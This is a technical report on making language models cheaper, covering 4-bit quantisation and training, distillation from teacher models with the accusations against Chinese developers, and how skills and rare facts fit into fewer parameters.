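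Quantisation can also hurt performance on long documents. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that 4-bit quantisation lowered average performance by up to 23 percent on texts of 128K tokens. In retrieval tests, accuracy fell up to five times as much in some other languages as in English.

K3 shows no such drop in Nvidia's tests. Nvidia converted K3's experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4 and many of its attention weights from 16 to 8 bits, without further training. The score on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, rose from 74.4 to 74.9, and the other five scores each changed by less than a point. Both versions have 4-bit experts, so these results don't show how a fully 16-bit K3 would compare.

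None of these studies tests recall of rare facts separately. MMLU mostly covers textbook knowledge, so its stable scores do not show that quantisation preserves recall of rare facts.

### Training in 8 or 4 bits

Kumar's team also studied training at low precision throughout. They found that rounding acts like a reduction in the number of parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The expression is cubed because weights, activations and the keys and values in attention each add their own rounding errors. On the cost side, the team assumed that processor time falls in proportion to the number of bits:

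training cost = (6/16) × N × D × P

At 16 bits, training compute is the usual 6 × N × D. The best precision is the one that needs the least compute per effective parameter. Kumar and colleagues estimate it at 7 to 8 bits, regardless of the compute budget. An optimum of 7.5 bits implies a γ of about 3.9, which gives the following figures for models trained on the same number of tokens.

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Size needed to match a 16-bit model | Training cost relative to 16 bits |
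|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.4 times | 0.72 |
| 4 | 26% | 3.7 times | 0.91 |
| 3 | 15% | 6.3 times | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6% | 15 times | 1.9 |

Under the formula, 8-bit training costs 28 percent less than 16-bit training, while 4-bit training costs only 9 percent less. The team fitted the formula to small models with integer formats and checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact optimal precision could differ for a frontier model with better 4-bit formats. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), other researchers treat rounding as a separate error added to the loss instead of a reduction in parameters.

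In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers tested 4-bit training at a larger scale. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. Training failed when they used 4 bits for every linear layer (the layers that multiply their inputs by a table of weights), so they kept 16 percent of these layers and the attention calculations in BF16, and stored the main copy of the weights in 32 bits.

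They also needed three techniques to control rounding errors:

- A mathematical transform mixes each group of 16 values, which spreads an outlier across the group.
- Weights share scales in square blocks of 16 by 16, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
- Random rounding prevents a steady bias in the gradients, the values that tell the program how to change the parameters. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 with a probability of 80 percent and 3 with a probability of 20 percent, so the average is still 2.2.

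The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 62.62 for the 8-bit model. It did better on GSM8K (92.3 against 89.1) but worse on the coding test HumanEval+ (57.4 against 59.9).

The researchers did not focus on speed, but a rough estimate is possible. Nvidia's GB200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers twice as fast. If 16 percent of the work in the 4-bit model's linear layers stays in BF16, a 16-bit format, those layers take 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 37 percent of the time they would take entirely in BF16. The 8-bit model keeps about 5 percent of its layers in BF16, so its linear layers take about 53 percent. The 4-bit run would then need about 30 percent less time for these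 layers than the 8-bit run.

The higher loss could cancel this saving. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 ended with a loss 2.5 percent above the 16-bit version, compared with 1.5 percent for NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.5 percent would take about 60 percent more tokens. Nvidia's researchers found that switching to 16 bits near the end of training narrows the gap, so developers can avoid some of these extra tokens.

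Better methods may also narrow the gap between NVFP4 and BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced it from 0.94 to 0.59 percent in experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) leaves open whether its findings hold for larger production runs. The evidence for 8-bit training is stronger, because DeepSeek used 8-bit precision for most of the multiplications when training DeepSeek-V3.

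### Why precision cannot keep falling

Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the precision twice, and halving it twice more would leave a single bit. The shared scales take up a growing share of the memory as parameters are stored in fewer bits, and rounding errors rise exponentially with each bit removed. A parameter stored in 2 bits cannot hold more than 2 bits of knowledge, which is at the low end of the estimates for how much language models store per parameter.

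Results for Kimi K2.5 already show diminishing returns from lowering precision. *GSQ* (2026) describes a method for quantising models to 2 or 3 bits. Lee and colleagues tested a version of Kimi K2.5 with 2.13 bits per expert weight, which kept 94.2 percent of the original's average score. A version with half of the experts removed and the rest left in 4 bits used almost the same memory, an average of 2.25 bits per original weight, and kept 98.0 percent. On these tests, storing fewer parameters worked better than storing all of them less precisely.

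Some developers still try lower precision. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is a community version of K3 whose values adapt to each group of weights instead of following a fixed pattern. At 2.5 bits per parameter, K3 would take up about 0.9 TB and fit on a single server with eight H200s. Better rounding methods can reduce the damage at a given number of bits, but they can't halve the model's size many more times.

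### What a FLOP count leaves out

A multiplication counts the same in FLOP whether the numbers have 4 bits or 16. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train in either 8 or 4 bits, although the processor time would differ. By Kumar's cost formula, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 8 bits were equivalent to about half as many in 16 bits. Two models with the same training FLOP can therefore need very different amounts of hardware.

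The same is true of inference. Lee and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 on eight B200s with two 4-bit weight formats, both of which take 4.5 bits per expert weight. Across 500 requests, the system generated 2,108 tokens per second with 16-bit arithmetic and about 7,600 with 4-bit arithmetic. The usual rule of 2 operations per active parameter gives the same FLOP for both.

Quantisation mostly reduces the memory and cost of running a model. K3's 4-bit experts cut its memory by 72 percent, but Moonshot introduced them only after pre-training, so they did not reduce pre-training compute.

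## How much of a large model can be distilled into a smaller one?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Unlike quantisation, it produces a new model, which can have far fewer parameters. A good student comes close to its teacher on some tests and falls far behind on others. Distillation also complicates comparisons between open-weight and closed developers, because Anthropic and the US government have accused several Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models.

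### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pre-training, the only target is the token that came next in the text. A teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the student can learn to match all of them. The loss for one position in the text is

L = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × ln p_S(a),

where the sum covers every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The temperature τ divides both models' raw scores before the program converts them into probabilities. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens count for more.

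Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With τ at 1, the loss is

−(0.7 × ln 0.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The distillation loss would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Ordinary training would only raise the probability of the correct answer, Canberra, while distillation also shows the student how plausible each alternative is. Some researchers think this helps because the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carry information, while others think the teacher's probabilities simply make the training signal less noisy.

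This method needs the teacher's raw scores for the whole vocabulary. Commercial services usually return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so developers mostly use their own models or open-weight ones as teachers. Google, Nvidia and Apple have trained models this way.

### Training on written answers

A developer can also fine-tune a student on text that the teacher has written, which requires only ordinary access to the teacher. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, which it built from DeepSeek-V3's base model:

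1. They collected problems in maths, code, science and logic, most of them with answers that a program could check.
2. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, including its reasoning.
3. A program checked the answers. Where fixed rules were not enough, DeepSeek-V3 compared them with a reference answer.
4. They kept only correct solutions and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples.
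5. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks.
6. They fine-tuned six existing open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on all 800,000 examples, going through the data two or three times.

The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens. Creating it took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. By the usual formula, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on the set takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for pre-training DeepSeek-V3.

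### When distillation saves compute

The largest controlled study of distillation in pre-training is *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge and colleagues at Apple and Oxford. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the probability-matching method. A temperature of 1 gave the best students, and mixing in the ordinary loss made little difference.

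Whether distillation saves compute depends on how much of the teacher's work one counts. With the usual rules of thumb, the full total is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T.

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The three terms are, in order, the compute needed to train the student, to produce the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and to train the teacher.

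Suppose a developer distils a 70-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 15 trillion tokens, into an 8-billion-parameter student using 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Running the teacher on those tokens takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times as much. Training the teacher took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 130 times as much as training the student.

Busbridge and colleagues found that if a teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training up to a compute threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training does as well or better, because the student can learn from the text without the teacher's errors. If the developer must train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is always the better use of the compute. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the developer will use the teacher to train several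 students or to serve users.

A better teacher can also produce a worse student. Busbridge's formula has roughly this form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation gap

The gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer, but it grows as the teacher improves, because a stronger teacher's predictions are harder to imitate. If a better teacher lowers the first term from 2.4 to 2.2 but raises the gap from 0.10 to 0.35, the student's loss rises from 2.50 to 2.55.

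An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that developers could predict the best teacher size from the student's size. Busbridge's team found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. A rule based on size therefore works only if developers train all the teachers in the same compute-optimal way.

These results are about pre-training loss in models much smaller than those at the frontier. They don't directly predict what happens when a developer fine-tunes an already trained model on a teacher model's reasoning, as DeepSeek did.

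### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The models distilled from R1 come much closer to its performance on some tests than on others. MATH contains competition problems that are easier than those in AIME, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests coding.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
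| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student keeps 97 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 87 percent on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student keeps 86 percent of the teacher's score on MATH, but it scores only 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test where guessing gives 25 percent. MATH is too easy to separate these models well, so it makes distillation look better than the other tests do. The two smallest Qwen students also started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for maths.

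The 32-billion-parameter student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory but almost as much compute per token, since R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of R1's compute per token, but it scores 24 points lower than R1 on AIME and 22 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

Training a small model on a strong teacher's answers worked better than reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead, the model scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled version. Guo and colleagues still expect that progress beyond existing models will need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models, which could have raised their scores.

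### Newer methods

A student model trained only to imitate finished answers gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the student consult a teacher through text while it works on long tasks, then uses the advice to score the student's own attempts. The full method scored 59.8 on the paper's main test, compared with 55.4 for training the student to imitate the advised responses and 47.5 for letting it consult the teacher without distillation. The method doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher could be a closed model.

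The paper's 9-billion-parameter student also scored 30.3 on software tasks without an adviser, nearly matching Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 30.6. That model has almost four times as many parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token (the "A3B" in its name). The student therefore needs less memory but about three times as much compute per token.

Very small distilled models have trouble finishing a solution even when they are given a correct beginning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how often distilled models could complete a correct chain of reasoning after being given the start of it. The success rate was 71 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85 percent with 1.7 billion and 92 percent with 4 billion. Most of the difference came from a group of harder solutions, on which the rate rose from 48 to 85 percent. Further distillation helped the larger models less, since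 they could already complete most of the solutions.

### Several-fold savings, probably not tenfold

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much distillation helps a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute. It concludes that distilling a stronger model can probably reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. The essay calls this a weak guess and gives three pieces of evidence for it.

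The first is the R1 students, which needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models for the same GPQA score and orders of magnitude less for the same MATH score. Epoch AI considers such a large difference between two tests a reason not to rely on either. DeepSeek fine-tuned these students on written samples, not on R1's probabilities as a note in the essay says, so they are better evidence of what a rival could do with access to a service alone.

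Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of six.

OpenAI's mini models run fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, but they often ask easy questions, and the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks. This is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence on compute, because the sizes are guesses and a smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train.

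Epoch AI adds several caveats. Smaller students lose more, and Epoch doubts that a student a hundred times smaller would keep the same broad skills. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, especially on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Closed developers can keep their best models to themselves, and a developer still needs large-scale reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

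### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and says the companies went through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
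|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, account data, technical infrastructure and reports from industry partners. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China.

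Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is legitimate and that leading developers routinely use it on their own models. It accuses rivals of breaking its terms and using false accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard practice.

The US government later made similar claims. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of distilling American models. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers questioned whether the accusation was technically plausible. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies of buying subscriptions in bulk and training on the outputs. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) reports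 that China's foreign ministry called these accusations "groundless". Analysts she interviewed attributed Chinese companies' progress to efficient methods, such as attention mechanisms that need less compute.

The three agencies also claimed that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million. That figure covers only GPU hours, so the source of the training text would not change it. The claim makes sense only if the figure is supposed to cover everything that went into the model's abilities, which DeepSeek never said it did.

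DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not include such text on purpose. Any developer that trains on recent web pages could have the same problem.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. This differs from what Anthropic alleges, because the Chinese companies released those models for others to use. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on data from DeepSeek's, and an analysis of word choice suggesting that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give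 this kind of evidence.

### How much could this data explain?

To estimate the amount of data, Epoch AI uses Nathan Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. If Anthropic's counts of exchanges are right, that gives about 1.5 billion tokens for DeepSeek, 34 billion for Moonshot and 130 billion for MiniMax. DeepSeek's total is about a third of the 4.3 billion tokens in the R1 dataset, and Moonshot's is about eight times that number.

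Moonshot's 34 billion tokens would be far too few for pre-training, at 0.2 percent of the 15.5 trillion used to pre-train Kimi K2. At the $20 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5's output, 15.5 trillion tokens would cost $310 million, while 34 billion would cost at most $680,000. A rival could easily afford enough output for fine-tuning, but could hardly buy enough to replace pre-training.

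Fine-tuning data can still have a large effect. On AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the R1 dataset scored 26 points higher than its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. Moonshot's alleged 34 billion tokens could therefore have noticeably improved coding and tool use, the skills Anthropic says Moonshot targeted. Those tokens are less likely to account for broad factual knowledge, which a model acquires mostly from trillions of tokens of pre-training text.

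A large model can also learn to reason without a teacher's solutions. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning from V3's base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, close to R1's 79.8. The base model's data included answers written by OpenAI models, which might have helped, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method therefore works without examples from a reasoning model, although the small model gained much less.

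Anthropic claims that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. This is plausible for particular skills, but the number of exchanges does not show it. Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 five months after the accusation, so the figures could miss a lot of data. But collecting data does not prove that the data improved a model. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the data, and no company has published such a test.

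### Counting the teacher's compute

A developer that reports a student's training compute normally leaves out the teacher's. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 student, the main amounts are:

| Training run | Compute |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student on R1's answers | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Pre-training the student's base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Pre-training the teacher's base model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

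The second figure assumes the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5. Turning DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1 took another 147,000 GPU hours, or about 6 percent of the pre-training time. Counting only the fine-tuning would give a total over 3,000 times too low. Adding the student's own pre-training corrects most of this error, and adding the teacher's training then roughly doubles the total.

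There is no single right way to divide the teacher's compute. DeepSeek trained six students on the same data and also offered R1 to users, so assigning all of R1's training compute to one student would overstate that student's share. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time has to include the teacher's training. If a strong teacher is already available, the compute a developer needs can be estimated from the student's training and the data alone.

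Developers of closed models also distil their own models, so leaving out the teacher's training compute can make a small closed model look efficient too. Whether the student is open or closed, a better score for the same reported compute may come from the teacher's training rather than a better algorithm. A student trained on Claude's answers is even harder to assess, because Anthropic does not publish how much compute it used to train Claude.

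## Which abilities fit into fewer parameters, and which do not?

The 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 kept 95 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA Diamond, so a small model retains some abilities much better than others. Research on model size over time has also found that the number of parameters needed for a given score on common tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge has fallen very quickly, while the number needed for obscure facts has hardly changed since 2023.

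### How researchers measure capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its real size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to get the same test scores. They calculate it as follows:

1. They trained six reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters, each on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to test questions from its size and training tokens.
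2. Models this small mostly guess, so their scores say little. The team therefore used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score.
3. To rate another model, they work backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size a reference model would need if it had trained on 1 trillion tokens.
4. They divide this size by the model's real size.

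MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so it scores about as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

Xiao and colleagues rated 29 open-weight base models, which are models that have been through pre-training but not fine-tuning. They used five tests: MMLU, MATH, a set of logic problems called BBH, and the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. The highest density at each point in time fitted the formula

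ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × days + constant,

which means that it doubled every ln(2)/0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The team calls this trend the Densing Law. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a later version with 51 models, released up to April 2025, found a doubling about every 3.5 months.

At that rate, density grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8 in a year. If a 70-billion-parameter model is the densest of its time, a model with 70/10.8 ≈ 6.5 billion parameters should match it a year later. This holds only for the kinds of test used to measure density.

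### What raises density

Xiao's team attributes the rise largely to more and better training text. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it longer.

The loss formula with Besiroglu's constants gives an estimate of this effect. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model would have a density of 2.9 without any improvement in algorithms or text, but training it would take five times as much compute. Density therefore measures how much capability fits into a given number of parameters, and it can rise while algorithmic efficiency falls. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC raise the same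 objection to measuring progress in parameters instead of compute.

Training aimed at the tests can also inflate density. Xiao and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because fine-tuning data may resemble the test questions. They acknowledge that many developers now add such data during pre-training and that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks, but they did not measure how much this raised the scores.

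The reference models are another weak point. The largest had fewer than a billion parameters and about 50 billion training tokens, so estimating a large model's effective size requires extrapolating far beyond them. The team trained them on the same text as MiniCPM-3-4B, one of its own models, so better text can't easily explain that model's density of 3. Longer training, a better design or an error in the extrapolation could explain it.

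Shrinking an existing model usually lowered its density. Xiao's team compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger ones they came from, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its parent. The team suspects that developers did not train the smaller versions long enough.

### Why facts take up space

A model that has learned long division can divide numbers it never saw in training, and a better training method may let a model with fewer parameters learn the skill. Arbitrary facts, such as the years when museums opened, each need their own storage, an assumption behind Li's size estimates. Regularities among facts, such as capitals often being large cities, save only a little space.

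Li's range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter comes from two measurements. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used synthetic facts and found about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues, who separated memorised text from general patterns, found about 3.6 bits. Multiplying by the number of parameters gives a ceiling. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it is

70 × 10⁹ × 2 / 8 = 17.5 GB at 2 bits, or 31.5 GB at 3.6 bits.

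The table shows what would happen to this ceiling if the Densing Law held for three years.

| Time | Parameters needed for the same scores | Ceiling at 2 bits | Ceiling at 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 billion | 17.5 GB | 31.5 GB |
| After 1 year | 6.5 billion | 1.6 GB | 2.9 GB |
| After 2 years | 600 million | 150 MB | 270 MB |
| After 3 years | 56 million | 14 MB | 25 MB |

The last model could hold less than a thousandth as much as the first. The trend must therefore eventually stop for tests that require broad knowledge, even if it continues for tests of skill.

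Real models store far fewer facts than the ceiling allows, partly because they also need parameters for language and skills. Lu and colleagues, cited by Li, estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Training text also contains far more detail than a model can keep. In Besiroglu's formula, even a perfect model has a loss of 1.82, or about 2.6 bits per token. At that rate, the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3 contain about 39 trillion bits that no model could predict without memorising them. At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 can store 2.4 trillion bits, or 6 percent of that. This estimate is rough because the constants come from a different set of text.

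Whether a model remembers a fact depends heavily on how often its training text repeats it. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists. On average, 7 percent of the models recognised a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59 percent recognised one with 10,000 or more. Even for well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent of the time, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

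### Factual recall since 2023

Li tested whether newer models store obscure facts more efficiently, using the questions from his study of model sizes. He took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months,

where N is the total number of parameters in billions. The coefficient β₂ gives the monthly gain for models of the same size.

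In these data, doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points to its score. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the score at a fixed size would rise by 4.5/3.5 ≈ 1.29 points a month. Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the gain could be zero.

The result clearly rules out the Densing Law's rate for these questions, but not slower progress. A gain of 0.33 points a month, the top of the interval, would double the density of factual recall about every 14 months. At 0.13 points a month, doubling would take almost three years.

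This finding has held up better than Li's estimates of closed models' sizes. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test on the first version of his data, which covered 96 models. They allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out reasoning variants and the open-weight models that had helped sort the questions, and tried both ways of handling negative scores. The monthly change was always within 0.4 points of zero.

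Li also collected developers' published scores on four standard tests and calculated the monthly gain at a fixed size.

| Test | Content | Open-weight models | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

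The tests that need the most reasoning show the fastest gains. SimpleQA matters most because Li didn't write its questions, and it shows the same flat trend as his own questions. But that trend is based on only ten models, so it is weak support. The gains on the other tests may come partly from training aimed at those tests.

### Weaknesses of the factual test

Li worked alone with AI agents. The check by Sturb and LawrenceC makes this less of a concern, but it used the same questions and mostly the same models.

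Refusals distort some of Li's size estimates and could also hide progress over time. The trend was also flat in the first version, which deducted points for wrong answers, but under both scoring rules a model gets no credit when it refuses a question it could have answered correctly.

Li's choice of questions favours size as an explanation. When sorting the questions into tiers, Li dropped about 15 percent of the candidates because a smaller model answered them correctly and a larger one did not. Some were ambiguous, but others may have been facts that only the smaller model had learned.

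The questions that separate large models are very obscure. Common facts fit into small models. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters answered 98 percent of the questions in the easiest tier, 79 percent in the second, 26 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters answered 99 percent in each of the two easiest tiers, 68 percent in the third and 34 percent in the fourth. Few users need to know when a small museum opened, though some need equally rare facts about a medicine or a software library.

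A flat average can also hide large differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8 percent, while the older DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 68.8 percent. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which is about the size of V4 Flash, scored only 53.8 percent. On Li's line, the 21 points between V4 Flash and ERNIE correspond to a twentyfold difference in size. Refusals and the choice of training text may each account for part of this gap. A developer can probably improve recall at a fixed size by training on more reference material, as long as the model is well below its storage ceiling.

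### Why both findings can be true

Li says his result falsifies the Densing Law, but he accepts the law for reasoning and other skills. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts. The two studies also measure progress differently. Xiao's team followed the densest model at each point in time, while Li estimated the average change across all models. The best models could therefore improve while the average stayed flat.

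These findings suggest that a small new model can replace a large old one for many tasks that depend on skill and common knowledge, but usually not for recalling rare facts. The rate at which skills fit into fewer parameters is much less certain than the difference between skills and facts, because longer training and test-specific data both inflate density.

### Total and active parameters

The most a mixture-of-experts model can store depends on its total parameters. In Li's study, total parameters also predicted recall better than active parameters did (an R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Sturb and LawrenceC caution that part of this gap is an artefact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. The gap was much smaller when they compared the typical error in estimating a model's size, which was a factor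 of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

It is also unclear whether a parameter in a sparse mixture-of-experts model stores as much as one in a dense model. Sturb and LawrenceC cite Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 1.4 bits per parameter for mixture-of-experts models, compared with 2 bits for dense ones. In Li's data, however, mixture-of-experts models scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of the same total size. Many of the dense models are older, so newer training text could explain the difference.

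Sparse designs let a developer increase how many facts a model can store without adding much compute per token. At 1.4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters could hold up to 490 GB of information. A dense model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would do about as much arithmetic per token but could hold only 26 GB, even at 2 bits per parameter.

### Looking facts up instead

A model with a search tool doesn't have to remember every fact. Mallen and colleagues (2023), cited by Li, found that retrieval succeeded on less popular facts where models' own memory failed. Chen and colleagues studied models' recall of earlier parts of a text. They suggest that tools or an external store can give a whole system the exact recall its model lacks, but they did not test this.

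Searching takes compute, because the model has to read the results. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model answers a short question from memory, processing 200 tokens in total. At the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP. A 6.5-billion-parameter model that also reads 10,000 tokens of search results needs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, nearly five times as much. The small model therefore uses less compute only if it searches on fewer than about one in five questions. It still needs much less memory, and search results can include facts newer than its training text.

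The model must also detect when it lacks a fact. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed on Li's hardest questions, 89 to 97 percent of the failures were wrong answers rather than "I don't know" responses. Models that guess like this may not search when they should. Small models can learn to guess less often, however. For the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, the figure was only 3 to 4 percent.

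Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for search. In 30 pairs of models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised scores on Li's questions by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared in the hardest tier. Reasoning seems to help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't recover a fact the model never learned.

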